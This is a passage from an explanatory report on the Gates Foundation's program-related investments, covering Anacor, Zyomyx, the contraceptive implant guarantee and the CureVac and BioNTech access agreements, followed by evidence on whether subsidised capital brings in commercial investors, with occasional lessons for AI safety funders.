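The Gates Foundation has gained lower prices for poor countries, research on diseases that drug companies neglect, and at least one huge profit it wasn't seeking. Its clearest success, halving the price of contraceptive implants, came from a guarantee, not from owning shares. Its contracts with vaccine companies were narrower than many people had assumed. When two of those companies developed COVID-19 vaccines, the foundation said its agreements with them did not cover the disease.

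### Planning to lose 10 percent

The foundation began making program-related investments (PRIs) in 2009 with a $400 million pilot. By 2016 it had more than $200 million in 20 equity stakes, more than $100 million in 11 loans and nearly $600 million in 12 guarantees, according to ImpactAlpha. It had made 14 direct investments in biotech companies, totalling about $167 million. It had also agreed to absorb some of private investors' losses in the Global Health Investment Fund. The Gates Foundation (2018) later put its total at $1.9 billion in more than 70 companies, and it has now backed more than 90.

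In 2016 the foundation expected to lose about 10 percent of the money. Acumen's estimate of 91 cents back per dollar implies a similar loss of 9 percent, but the two portfolios are very different. About two-thirds of the Gates total was in guarantees, which the foundation pays out on only if something goes wrong. If the foundation expected to pay nothing on those, a 10 percent loss on the whole $900 million would be $90 million, or 30 percent of the $300 million it had put into shares and loans.

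Julie Sunderland, who set up the investment team, explained to the Stanford Social Innovation Review how it decides whether such a loss is worth taking. Before each deal, the team estimates the share of the money that the foundation is unlikely to get back, which it calls the "risk share". For example, if the HIV team wants a $10 million investment with a risk share of 50 percent, $5 million comes out of its grant budget and the rest from the pool for investments. The HIV team then has to decide whether the deal will do as much good as $5 million in grants.

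This resembles Brest and colleagues' test for a concessionary investment. Charging the programme's own budget also gives its staff a reason not to exaggerate the benefit. But the risk share doesn't measure additionality, so the team has to judge that separately. The Gates Foundation lists additionality among its criteria and says it looks for projects that may not happen, or may do less good, without the foundation.

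Much of the public evidence about individual deals comes from *Making Markets Work for the Poor*, a 2016 magazine supplement that the foundation sponsored. Foundation staff reviewed the articles before publication, but the reporters saw internal memos and interviewed more than three dozen people, and several of the articles describe failures in detail. The supplement is therefore a good guide to how those deals worked. It can't show how often the foundation succeeds, because it covers only eight of 47 deals and foundation staff chose which ones.

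### Anacor's accidental profit

Anacor Pharmaceuticals was a small Californian company that had found a way to make drugs from boron compounds. Nonprofit researchers had already worked with it on a promising treatment for sleeping sickness. In 2013 the foundation agreed to pay Anacor to look for drugs against tuberculosis and two diseases caused by parasitic worms, river blindness and elephantiasis. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the research contracts eventually came to $18.3 million.

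The foundation also bought $5 million of Anacor's shares, about 2 percent of the company. Anacor was already listed on Nasdaq, so it could in principle have sold shares to anyone. But the research would occupy its scientists for three years and probably never produce a profitable drug. Paul Klingenstein, a venture capitalist on Anacor's board, said he didn't think the company would have accepted the research deal without the share purchase. He said this after the deal had worked out well for everyone, but his account is plausible because the investment gave Anacor cash and showed other investors that a well-informed buyer thought highly of its technology.

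Buying shares also helped the foundation get rights it wanted from Anacor. In a side letter, a contract separate from the share purchase, Anacor promised to sell any product developed with the foundation's money at an affordable price in developing countries. It also promised to open its library of boron compounds to the foundation and to academic, government and nonprofit researchers. David Rossow, an investment officer at the foundation, said such rights are often easier to get by buying shares than by making a grant. If the foundation had asked to license the patents for particular diseases and countries, he said, companies would probably have demanded more than the rights were worth.

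Anacor's market value rose from $221 million to about $4.5 billion in the two and a half years that the foundation held its stake. The foundation sold 99 percent of its shares in November 2015 and made $86.7 million, roughly 17 times what it had paid. That was enough to cover the research contracts more than four times over, and it was more than half of all the money the foundation had put directly into biotech companies by 2016.

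The gain came from a settlement and from drugs for toenail fungus and eczema, not from work on tuberculosis or river blindness. Valeant, another drug company, paid Anacor $142 million to settle a dispute. Anacor won approval for its toenail fungus treatment and found a partner to sell it. The eczema drug did well in its final trials, and that news alone sent the shares up 65 percent in a week.

The research for poor countries had meanwhile produced about 900 new molecules. Some looked promising against river blindness, elephantiasis and tuberculosis, but were still at an early stage. The research would have produced the same molecules even if the toenail treatment had failed and the foundation's shares had become worthless. So the 17-fold return is no evidence that the investment achieved its charitable purpose, and a foundation that judged its staff by such returns would push them towards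 companies with profitable products like the toenail treatment.

The profit was incidental, so it didn't break the PRI rules. It gave the foundation more to spend on other work, and Sunderland gave polio eradication in Pakistan as an example. The foundation kept the last 1 percent of its shares to secure its access to the compound library until 2018.

### Zyomyx and Uversity

Zyomyx, also in California, had developed a test that counted CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV attacks. Doctors used the count to decide who should get HIV drugs first, because there was not enough money to treat everyone. The existing tests needed electricity and cost $8 to $15, and patients often had to travel to a larger clinic and return weeks later for the result. More than half never returned. Zyomyx's test took less than ten minutes, needed no electricity and would have cost $6 if the company had made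 millions of them.

The foundation lent Zyomyx $10 million in 2011 because private investors weren't interested. The foundation's staff had warned in a memo that it "should expect to lose all its money", according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It lent another $6 million the next year, on top of $7 million in grants.

The foundation provided some of the money as a loan instead of a grant because it wanted a claim on the technology. Zyomyx put up its patents as collateral, so the foundation could take them if the company went bankrupt. The agreement also capped the profit Zyomyx could make on tests sold in developing countries. In 2013 the drug company Mylan invested $6 million in Zyomyx, and the foundation used its rights as a lender to make Mylan accept the same access terms.

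The contract worked as intended, but the company failed. The estimated cost of the production lines rose from $25 million to more than $40 million. Zyomyx found no other new investors, since they had little reason to take a big risk on a product with capped profits and poor customers. Then the World Health Organization recommended that doctors monitor patients by measuring the virus directly, which reduced the need for CD4 tests. Zyomyx began to shut down in August 2014. The foundation had spent about $23.5 million and lost its entire investment. It asked another organisation to look after the patents and find a company that could use them, but saw little chance of success.

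The first loan may still have been a good decision. Supporters expected the test to save about $130 million a year, more than five times what the foundation spent in total. Even a fairly small chance of success could have justified the risk, and nobody else was going to pay. The foundation's continued support is harder to defend. In June 2014 the manager of the investment wrote that Zyomyx had consistently missed its targets and overspent for three and a half years, which was almost the whole life of the loan.

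The foundation's first purchase of shares in a start-up went wrong for a different reason. In 2010 it paid $2 million for 20 percent of Uversity, whose app let new college students meet online. The foundation hoped the app would help low-income students stay in college. In a side letter, Uversity agreed to sign up a quota of new community colleges, the two-year colleges that many of those students attend, or give the money back.

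Uversity met its quota, but doing so hurt the company. In 2013 it signed up 31 community colleges, which paid an average of $3,000 each, while the four-year colleges it was designed for paid about $18,000 a year. All 31 together brought in about as much as five of its usual customers. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unintended Consequences*, the effort took six months, during which Uversity neglected better-paying colleges and missed its revenue targets.

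The app was also wrong for community colleges. Four-year colleges mainly bought it to persuade admitted students to enrol, but community colleges accept every qualified applicant. Uversity's value fell so far that a later funding round practically wiped out the foundation's first stake, and another company bought the business in 2015. Uversity had other problems, including inexperienced managers and an unproven business model, so the quota was not solely to blame. But the foundation's own programme officer agreed that the quota had been an extra burden.

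Sunderland said the foundation now looks for companies whose commercial goals largely overlap with its charitable ones. An AI safety funder could easily repeat the Uversity mistake. For example, it might require a company that sells security tests to large AI developers to also serve a dozen university labs. The company would meet the requirement, but its best engineers might spend half a year on customers who can't pay.

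### The contraceptive implant guarantee

A contraceptive implant is a small device that a health worker places under the skin, where it prevents pregnancy for three to five years. In 2012 one cost about $18, and clinics in poor countries could not get enough of them. The high price made it difficult for aid agencies and health ministries to buy more. The two main producers, Bayer and Merck, were reluctant to make more because aid agencies' orders were hard to predict. Low prices would have been profitable at high volumes, but neither company wanted to build the capacity before it was sure of the orders.

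The foundation and three other funders solved this by taking on the risk that the orders would not come:

1. In January 2013, Bayer agreed to cut its price from $18 to $8.50 for six years.
2. In return, the funders promised that buyers would order at least 27 million of its implants over those years. Merck cut its price a few months later in exchange for a promise of 13 million, according to Sida's *Increase access to contraceptives*, an account by the Swedish government's aid agency.
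3. Aid agencies and governments went on ordering implants as before, but at the new price.
4. If orders fell below the agreed number in any year, the funders would pay for the missing implants so that others could distribute them, or compensate the company in cash. The foundation described these terms in a sponsored article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

The funders pledged $340 million, the full price of 40 million implants at $8.50 each, so the companies would have been covered even if nobody had ordered any. The foundation's share was $120 million according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact*, but 29 percent, or about $99 million, according to Sida. Sida also reports that Norway's aid agency took 49 percent of the risk, and that Sida and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation took 11 percent each.

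The table shows what the funders would have owed for one year if they had spread the 40 million implants evenly over the six years, at 6.7 million a year.

| Implants ordered that year | Funders pay | Gates Foundation's share (29%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0 | $0 |
| 5 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| None | $57 million | $16 million |

Buyers ordered more than 10 million in 2015, so in 2016 the foundation expected to pay nothing.

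The funders still carried a real risk for six years and charged the companies no fee for it. Sida calculated that the fee it waived was worth 21 million Swedish kronor. At the same rate, the fee for the whole guarantee would have been about 190 million kronor, or roughly $30 million at the exchange rate of the time. The foundation also promised more than it meant to, because it signed with Bayer first and Merck later and so guaranteed almost three times the world's previous demand. A large shortfall could have used up the reserves for all of its PRIs.

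The foundation was willing to take this risk partly because it knew the market better than the companies did. It worked closely with the governments that paid for most of the contraceptives and gave grants to some of the organisations that bought them, so it could see that the orders would probably come. This is the exception that Brest and colleagues allow for investors with better knowledge.

*Scaling Up Access to Implants* (Braun and Grever, 2020) evaluated the wider programme, which also trained health workers and coordinated supplies. It found that yearly purchases for 69 of the world's poorest countries rose from 1.7 million implants in 2010 to 10.8 million in 2018. In 12 African countries, the share of women using implants rose from an average of 1.9 percent in earlier surveys to 8.1 percent in later ones. *Are Procured Quantities of Implants Adequate and Appropriate?* (Akhlaghi, Heaton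 and Chandani, 2019) found that the surge in orders had not led to overstocking.

The guarantee probably caused a good part of this growth, since price had been the main obstacle, but nobody can say how much. Demand was already rising before 2012. That year, donors at a summit in London pledged more than $2 billion for family planning, and the World Health Organization later recommended that more kinds of health worker be allowed to insert implants. Another implant, Sino-implant (II), had also been available since 2007. It cost about a third as much as the others, according to *Liftoff*, an article on implant use in Africa, and the Gates Foundation had helped to introduce it too. The people Braun and Grever interviewed said too much was happening at once for them to trace cause and effect clearly.

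Braun and Grever also report savings of more than $500 million, the difference between what buyers paid and what the same implants would have cost at the old price of $18 each. But buyers would not have ordered nearly as many at that price, so much of the $500 million is money they would never have spent. The real benefit of the lower price was that far more women could get an implant.

The price cut also shifted some costs to donors and governments, who had to pay for training after Bayer and Merck stopped providing most of their support for it. One manufacturer told the evaluators that the thin profit margin made it hard to win internal support for expanding production. Private clinics could not buy at the new price, although nearly 60 percent of Nigerian women who use family planning get it from private sources. According to *What Have We Learned?*, an article about a different contraceptive,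 buyers had decided how many implants to order based more on global targets than on each country's demand or the capacity of its clinics.

Bayer and Merck promised to keep the lower price until 2023, five years after the guarantee ended. But when demand began to outgrow supply again, the foundation was reluctant to offer another guarantee. Its staff worried that companies would start to insist on guarantees for things they would have done anyway. The foundation instead helped a Chinese company enter the market as a competitor, and turned down that company's request for a guarantee.

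A guarantee suits a product that already works. Contraceptive implants had existed for about 30 years, and women were asking for them. A guarantee could not have rescued Zyomyx, because its test was unfinished and its customers' need for the test was shrinking.

### What the CureVac contract promised

The foundation also tries to lower prices through conditions on its investments. According to its *Investment Approach*, it seeks global access commitments from the companies it backs. A **global access agreement** obliges a company to make specified products available and affordable in poor countries.

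One of the most important was with CureVac, a German company developing vaccines from messenger RNA, or mRNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a protein. The foundation bought $52 million of its shares in 2015. CureVac had to accept the access commitments before it could receive the money. The contract took effect on 13 February of that year, and its opening, published in Law Insider's *Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2020), identifies the investment as a PRI.

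The commitments apply to products that the foundation pays for. CenterWatch reported that the first projects under the deal were for diseases such as rotavirus and HIV. If CureVac used the same technology to make a vaccine for another disease with someone else's money, the commitments would not cover it.

Even for covered diseases, the foundation's access rights could be subject to another party's. Law Insider's *Common use of Global Access Commitments Clause in Contracts* quotes a clause under which this would happen for projects on certain pathogens to which a third party already had rights under an earlier agreement. The party's name is redacted in the public version of the contract. A company can't promise the same rights twice, so a funder needs to see the company's earlier contracts before relying on a new one.

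CureVac promised to sell the products affordably in poor countries, as Fierce Biotech's *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and CureVac collaborate to accelerate development* reported. It remained free to sell them in rich countries on its own terms. Companies accept such agreements mainly because they keep this freedom in rich countries and give up little profit by charging less in poor countries, which could never have paid the full price.

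The foundation also needs a remedy if a company abandons the work. Paul Brest described the usual terms in a 2016 review of the foundation's investments, quoted in ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19 test*. The side letters let the foundation obtain the intellectual property rights it would need to continue the project with another partner. They also let it withdraw its investment if the company isn't fulfilling the agreed charitable purposes.

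Each remedy has a weakness. The licence lets another company use the patents, but that company still needs a factory, skilled staff and a reason to make the product, and no company wanted Zyomyx's patents. The right to withdraw works best against a company that is doing moderately well, because a bankrupt company can't repay anything and a very successful one can repay easily. Uversity took its quota seriously because it would have struggled to repay $2 million.

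### The COVID-19 test

In 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the foundation invested $55 million in BioNTech, another German mRNA company. BioNTech and its partner Pfizer went on to produce the first COVID-19 vaccine that US regulators cleared. The foundation had also given several grants to Moderna, which produced the second. The foundation therefore had access agreements with the companies behind the two leading vaccines and with CureVac, which was developing its own.

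Those agreements did not bring cheap vaccines to poor countries. COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines for countries of all incomes, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered fewer than 82 million by 10 June. The World Health Organization estimated that only 0.3 percent of doses given so far had gone to low-income countries. Pfizer and Moderna were reportedly charging rich countries $20 to $40 a dose and serving them first.

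ImpactAlpha concluded that the agreements had failed their biggest test because they gave the foundation and its allies no bargaining power when they most needed it. The failure mattered beyond the foundation's own investments, because Bill Gates had cited voluntary agreements like these when he argued against suspending vaccine patents. ImpactAlpha also questioned whether the investments still served a charitable purpose, as US tax law requires, and said the foundation had a duty to take its money back if they did not. ImpactAlpha was not a habitual opponent of the foundation and had worked with it on the 2016 supplement.

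A spokesman for the foundation replied that its investments in CureVac and BioNTech and its grants to Moderna came before COVID-19, and that the agreements "do not cover COVID-19 infection as a target condition". He said that all the foundation's agreements included access terms, but that these applied to the products it had funded. The foundation had also committed more than $1.8 billion to the wider pandemic response.

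The reply answers the question about charitable purpose well. An investment in vaccines for HIV or tuberculosis can serve a charitable purpose even if the company makes a fortune from something else, as Anacor did. There is also evidence that the foundation enforces the rights it has. In 2018 it helped expose financial problems at the Abraaj Group, a private equity firm that ran a $1 billion health fund, and Abraaj had to give up the fund.

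It is a poor answer to the complaint about strategy. The foundation had backed mRNA partly because the same method could produce vaccines for many diseases. A contract that covers only diseases named in advance will not cover the next new disease, when a fast, flexible method is most valuable. The foundation could have asked for terms covering any vaccine the company made during a declared pandemic.

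But BioNTech might well have refused such a clause, because it would have covered the company's most profitable possible product and the foundation was offering only $55 million. The right to withdraw wouldn't have added much pressure, since BioNTech and Pfizer would take in $55 million by selling fewer than three million doses at $20 each. The US government was paying Moderna far more than any charity could, and it demanded no promises about fair access. Michael Sheldrick of Global Citizen, an advocacy group, said that after this any commitment Moderna might have made to supply poor countries at cost "went out the window".

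A low price alone would not have secured the supply. The Serum Institute, an Indian manufacturer, was already supplying COVAX with AstraZeneca's vaccine for $3 to $5 a dose. When infections surged in March 2021, India stopped exporting vaccines and COVAX lost that supply. To be useful in an emergency, a contract would also have had to reserve a number of doses and a place in the queue, and preferably provide for a second factory in another country.

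### CEPI's terms

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) should have been better placed to demand all this. The Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the governments of Norway and India founded it in 2017 to develop vaccines against new epidemics and make them widely available, so it could plan for an outbreak in its contracts from the start. CEPI and CureVac's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019) has a clause headed "Outbreak and Risk of Outbreak in the Field". The phrase "in the Field" suggests that even this clause was limited to an agreed area of work.

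When the pandemic came, CEPI put speed first, giving Moderna a grant in January 2020 to start work on a vaccine. Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said that global access was not a condition of that grant or of its funding for eight other vaccine developers, according to ImpactAlpha. He said he would do the same again, because small, unconditional grants had got the work started quickly. He may have been right about the first weeks, when a month of negotiation could have led to more deaths than a better contract would have prevented. But CEPI gave up its best chance to set terms, because within months the companies had much richer customers.

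CEPI included access commitments in at least some of its COVID-19 agreements. A review published by CEPI (2022) examined 28 agreements with 17 partners. It recommended that CEPI monitor those commitments more often and more thoroughly, and that one member of each project's oversight group be responsible for access. It also warned that the technologies most useful against an unknown future disease are competitive assets, so CEPI can't assume that companies will want its money.

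A funder can impose strict terms on a company with no other offers, like Zyomyx, but that company is more likely to fail and leave nothing to share. A company that is clearly going to succeed no longer needs the funder. The best opportunity is early, when the technology looks promising and the company still needs money or credibility, as Anacor did in 2013.

The terms also have to bind whoever owns the company later. BioNTech agreed to take over CureVac in June 2025 (CureVac, 2025). At Zyomyx, the foundation had protected itself against a change of ownership by making Mylan accept its terms, which it could do because it was a lender with a claim on the patents. A small shareholder can rarely block a sale, so the original contract needs to say that the company's promises pass to any buyer.

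An AI safety funder could face the same drafting problem with a company that makes tools for testing AI models. Suppose the contract gives independent researchers free use of any tool built with the funder's money. The company could then build a much better tool with a venture fund's money and charge researchers whatever it liked. The funder would be better protected if the contract covered every tool the company makes for detecting a particular danger, whoever pays for it, but it would have to ask for that before the venture fund invested.

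## Does subsidised capital bring in commercial investors?

Subsidised capital can bring in commercial investors, but the best evidence comes from small research grants to young companies. The evidence for guarantees and other ways of protecting investors is much weaker. Funders often publish how much money they have "mobilised", but those totals include money that investors might have put in anyway.

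**Catalytic capital** is money invested at higher risk or for a lower return so that other investors will join. Blended finance combines it with commercial money, as Breakthrough Energy's Catalyst fund does.

### Who bears the losses

Suppose a fund wants to lend $10 million to small clinics in a poor country. Commercial lenders would charge 9 percent interest, but they worry that too many clinics will fail to repay. A foundation could help with a first-loss layer, a guarantee or a soft loan.

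With a first-loss layer, the foundation puts in $2 million and the lenders put in $8 million. Losses come out of the foundation's money until it is gone. With a guarantee, the lenders put in the whole $10 million and the foundation promises to cover half of their losses. With a soft loan, the foundation lends $2 million at 1 percent interest alongside the lenders' $8 million, and they all share losses in proportion to what they lent.

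| Total loss | First-loss layer | Guarantee | Soft loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Foundation $1m, lenders $0 | Foundation $0.5m, lenders $0.5m | Foundation $0.2m, lenders $0.8m |
| $3m | Foundation $2m, lenders $1m | Foundation $1.5m, lenders $1.5m | Foundation $0.6m, lenders $2.4m |
| $6m | Foundation $2m, lenders $4m | Foundation $3m, lenders $3m | Foundation $1.2m, lenders $4.8m |

The first-loss layer protects lenders completely against small losses, but the guarantee is worth more to them if losses are very large. A guarantee also lets the foundation keep its cash for now, though it may later have to pay up to $5 million. The soft loan cuts the clinics' average interest rate from 9 percent to 7.4 percent, which should make defaults rarer, but it gives lenders little protection when they do happen.

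A funder can also take a risk by investing earlier than others on the same terms. *Measuring the Impact of MacArthur's C3 Investments* (Coustan and Champion, 2026) reports that the MacArthur Foundation did this in six of its first 11 catalytic investments. This may be the cheapest way to help, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary investing.

### What leverage ratios count

Funders often judge these deals by the **leverage ratio**, which is other investors' money divided by the mission investor's money. This ratio doesn't measure the subsidy. In the clinic example, it is 4 for both the first-loss layer and the soft loan, but a $3 million loss would cost the foundation $2 million with the first-loss layer and $600,000 with the soft loan.

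Published ratios are often much higher than 4 to 1. Breakthrough Energy Ventures claims about 10 to 1, and Acumen's figures imply more than 8 to 1. The Rockefeller and MacArthur foundations launched the Zero Gap Fund in 2019 to back new ways of financing development. It has helped mobilise more than $1 billion with $30 million, or over 33 to 1, according to ImpactAlpha's *Rockefeller's Zero Gap Fund continues to pay dividends*.

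MacArthur reports a ratio of 24 to 1 for its $128.5 million of catalytic investments, most of them in funds. It publishes enough detail to show how much the ratio depends on what is counted.

| Money counted | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The funds, their managers' later funds, and money raised by the companies and projects they backed | $6.1bn | 47 |
| The funds and their managers' later funds (MacArthur's headline figure) | $3.1bn | 24 |
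| Only funds where MacArthur judged its influence to be high | $1.3bn | 10 |
| The same, without the SDG Loan Fund | $232m | 2.7 |

The top row adds amounts that Coustan and Champion report separately. They leave the companies' fundraising out of the headline figure because MacArthur's influence on it was indirect or nonexistent. The Zero Gap Fund's $1 billion is money of this kind, so MacArthur leaves it out too, even though it supplied half the fund.

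The bottom row excludes a $25 million guarantee that helped to create a $1.1 billion loan fund for developing countries. MacArthur believes the fund could not have been created without the guarantee. If so, the guarantee was extremely effective, but it is a poor guide to what the next one would achieve.

Several funders can also claim credit for the same money. Rockefeller and MacArthur could each divide Zero Gap's $1 billion by their own $15 million and report a ratio of 67 to 1. MacArthur considered only proposals that already had a matching commitment of catalytic capital, so every deal had at least one other funder that could make a similar claim. The most common co-investors were other foundations, so some of the mobilised money wasn't commercial.

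Zero Gap invested $3 million in a fund that Horizon Capital was raising for Ukraine in 2022, during the Russian invasion. The money helped the fund reach its first close, when a fund has enough commitments to start investing, and it eventually raised $362 million. The $3 million may have mattered a lot at that moment, but if ten investors had each put in the same amount at the first close, all ten could have claimed a ratio of about 120 to 1.

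Even a ratio that only one funder claims doesn't measure what the funder caused. That would be

effect per dollar = (others' money with the funder − others' money without the funder) / funder's money.

The foundation would report a ratio of 4 to 1, $8 million of commercial loans to its own $2 million, however much the clinics' lenders would have lent without the first-loss layer. If they would have lent $5 million, the foundation's money brought in an extra $3 million, or $1.50 per dollar. If they would have lent the full $10 million, the effect is (8 − 10) / 2 = −1, so each foundation dollar displaced a commercial dollar.

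Coustan and Champion acknowledge that nobody can be certain how much money an investor mobilised. They judged MacArthur's influence partly from when it committed its money and partly from what the fund managers told them, and those managers may want more money from MacArthur.

### Comparing grant winners with near-misses

To estimate what would have happened without a subsidy, researchers need similar companies that didn't get one. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found them among applicants for the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research grants.

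Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants there would be. The competitions had 11 applicants on average and one or two winners. If there were two grants, the companies ranked second and third were probably about equally good, but only the second got the money. Howell compared companies just above and just below the cutoff in many competitions, which comes close to a randomised experiment.

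In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, Howell (2014) found that a first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. At that rate, about 11 grants costing $1.7 million in total would lead to one more company raising venture capital. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of money. Howell concluded that investors probably weren't responding to the government's endorsement.

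The grants also increased winners' number of employees by about 19 percent and their revenue by 15 percent, according to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), which used data on more than 4,500 applicants.

This is the strongest evidence that subsidy can attract private money, but the comparison doesn't show that total venture investment rose by as much as the grant winners gained. Venture funds have limited money, so a fund that invests in a winner may pass over another company.

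First-round winners could apply for a further $1 million, but this larger grant had no measurable effect on their chance of raising venture capital. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research, partly attributes this to rules that barred companies from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners didn't apply, and a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. The rules seem to have kept some of the most promising companies from applying.

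Howell also found that grants appeared to displace private investment at larger companies that had won many of them. That may help explain why an earlier, much smaller study of the same federal programme reached a more negative conclusion. Wallsten (2000) compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants and found that the grants displaced the companies' own research spending, according to slides published by the National Academies.

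The way a funder chooses projects can also affect whether commercial investors follow. The US Air Force used to run competitions for narrowly specified technologies, and winning one had no measurable effect on whether a company raised venture capital. In 2018 it added competitions in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, and winning one of these made venture investment more likely. An AI safety funder might therefore attract more commercial investment by describing a broad problem than by specifying the product it wants.

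Competitions also use up applicants' time. Investors and founders told Howell that an energy application could take one or two employees two months. If all 11 applicants in an average competition took that long, they would together use two to four years of staff time competing for about $255,000.

### ARPA-E's start-ups

The evidence is less clear for ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research and closely manages the projects. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with 1,262 other clean technology companies of similar age.

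The ARPA-E start-ups filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier patents and funding. But they were no more likely to survive, find a buyer or go public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. With only 25 companies, the venture capital result is very imprecise. A closely matched comparison gives a best estimate of almost twice as much venture capital as similar companies raised, with a plausible range from 30 percent less to five times as much.

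ARPA-E's winners did much better than good applicants it rejected. That could mean the awards worked, or that ARPA-E picked better companies. Before the awards, 56 percent of the winners had raised venture capital, compared with 18 percent of the rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but ARPA-E's programme directors relied heavily on their own judgement and may have spotted strengths that the data don't capture. The agency didn't rank its applicants, so the researchers couldn't compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed out, as Howell did.

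### Following a development bank

Development banks lend much larger sums than these agencies give in grants. *Mobilization Effects of Multilateral Development Banks* (Broccolini, Lotti and colleagues, 2019) examines 21,373 syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together to one borrower. The loans went to companies in 117 developing countries between 1993 and 2017.

The researchers tested whether commercial banks lent more to an industry in a particular country, such as Brazilian manufacturing, after a development bank had joined a loan there. They controlled for anything that affected the whole country or the whole industry in a given year, and counted only loans that the development bank had not joined.

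Each dollar from a development bank led to about seven dollars of commercial lending over three years. Loans to industries that received development bank money also ran about a year longer. Some effects were weaker in low-income countries.

The seven-dollar estimate is less secure than Howell's result. When the researchers measured lending per person, the effect was statistically significant only after they dropped countries with few loans. One test also showed a weak sign that commercial lending had begun to grow before the development bank arrived, so something else, such as a new oil discovery, could have attracted both kinds of lender. The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by allowing each industry in each country to follow its own trend, and most of their results held up.

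The study also doesn't test whether subsidies work, because the development banks made these loans on commercial terms. If the banks did attract other lenders, it was probably through their expertise, their influence with governments or the signal their presence sent. An AI safety funder without similar standing shouldn't expect to attract seven dollars for each dollar it invests.

### How much of the money is private?

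The best-known figures for blended finance come from Convergence, an industry network. Its *Blended Finance & Leveraging Concessionality* (2023) covers 340 deals and reports an average of $4.10 in commercially priced money for each subsidised dollar. But private investors supplied only $1.80 of that, and most of the rest came from development banks and other public or charitable investors. In half of the deals, private investors put in 60 cents or less per subsidised dollar. Deals led by foundations or charities attracted 90 cents on average.

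These leverage ratios don't measure how much commercial investment the subsidy caused. The data include only deals that went ahead, so a deal that collapsed after its subsidy attracted no investors doesn't lower the average. Convergence also left out ratios above 20, which lowers the average.

Little of the private finance mobilised by public development funders goes to the poorest countries. The OECD's *Private Finance Mobilisation Report 2026* (2026) estimates that these funders mobilised $77 billion in 2024. From 2021 to 2024, middle-income countries received 69 percent of the private money and the least developed countries 8 percent. Funders may spend fewer dollars in the poorest countries, so these shares don't show that each subsidised dollar attracts less private money there. In Convergence's data, deals in sub-Saharan Africa attracted $1.80 of private money per subsidised dollar,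 the same as the overall average.

The OECD's total also can't show whether private investors needed the help, because its method assumes that investors in simple co-financing would not have invested without public money.

### The Global Health Investment Fund

The Gates Foundation used a guarantee to attract private investors to the Global Health Investment Fund, which it joined as a partner in 2012. The fund finances drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for diseases that mainly affect poorer countries.

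Suppose investors put $100 million into a drug development fund and a foundation promises to cover half of their losses. If failed trials cost the fund $40 million, the investors and the foundation each lose $20 million. Investors can then accept riskier projects, but the fund still needs products that earn money, because the guarantee doesn't make a drug more likely to work or help poor patients pay for it.

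One source of money was the sale of a priority review voucher. The US government awards these vouchers for certain neglected-disease drugs, and the developer can sell them to other companies. The Gates Foundation's *Global Health Investment Fund* lists a voucher sale by the fund and Medicines Development for Global Health, a drug developer. It also links the fund to new malaria nets that prevented 13 million cases in sub-Saharan Africa. How much credit the fund deserves for the nets depends on how much later they would have reached people without it.

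The foundation has exited the investment, but it gives no figure for the investors' return or the cost of the guarantee. The exit could have followed a profit or a loss. The fund shows that private investors will finance work on neglected diseases when a foundation shares the risk, but we don't know whether they earned enough to do it again without that protection.

### Paying too much

A subsidy can bring in investors and still be larger than they need. Suppose the clinic fund has a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million and otherwise loses nothing. A $2 million first-loss layer would cost the foundation $1 million on average, while a $1 million layer would cost $500,000. If the lenders would have accepted the smaller layer, the larger one gives them an extra $500,000 on average without opening more clinics.

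With the smaller layer, the lenders put in $9 million and the leverage ratio rises from 4 to 9. A high ratio can therefore be a sign that the foundation bargained well. But Convergence warns that high ratios may also indicate easy deals and unnecessary subsidies. It wants funders to publish their terms, which would let the next foundation see how small a subsidy had been enough.

Tax credits for people who invest in start-ups show that a subsidy can raise investment without achieving much else. In US states that offered them, the number of these investments rose by about 18 percent, but Howell and her co-authors found no increase in new high-tech companies or jobs. Professional investors in risky start-ups paid little attention to the credits. One told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." Many investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made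 anyway, and some were insiders at the company or relatives of the founder.

That attitude is a problem for an AI safety funder hoping to attract venture capital with a guarantee. In the $100 million venture fund described earlier, covering half the losses on the twelve failed companies would have cost a foundation $24 million. The fund's one big winner was worth $140 million. Venture investors may care more about finding another company like that than about losing less on the failures. Loss protection suits lenders better, because they earn only interest however well the borrower does.

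Funders can avoid displacing or overpaying private investors in several ways. The IFC's *Role of Blended Finance in an Evolving Global Context* recommends using subsidies only temporarily, to prove that a new business model or technology can work. Howell's results support funding young companies that have won few grants, since each earlier award reduced a new grant's effect on patents by about 20 percent.

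An AI safety funder that checks what other investors have offered a company can also limit its own contribution to the amount the company still needs.

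## How is impact measured, and how often is it overstated?

Most impact measurement counts what a company sold or how many people it served. Investors check less often whether those people are better off, and rarely work out how much of the improvement their money caused. **Impact washing** means claiming a social or environmental benefit that the investment did not produce or that nobody checked. There is good evidence that many funds that hold listed shares overstate what they do. Private funds publish much less, so nobody knows how common impact washing is among them.

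### From money spent to benefit caused

*Impact in Public Equities* (Veronese, 2021) gives the example of a company that sells cheap prescription glasses to poor people in a developing country. Suppose a foundation invests $1 million in such a company and it sells 100,000 pairs.

| Stage | What it counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Dollars invested | 1,000,000 | |
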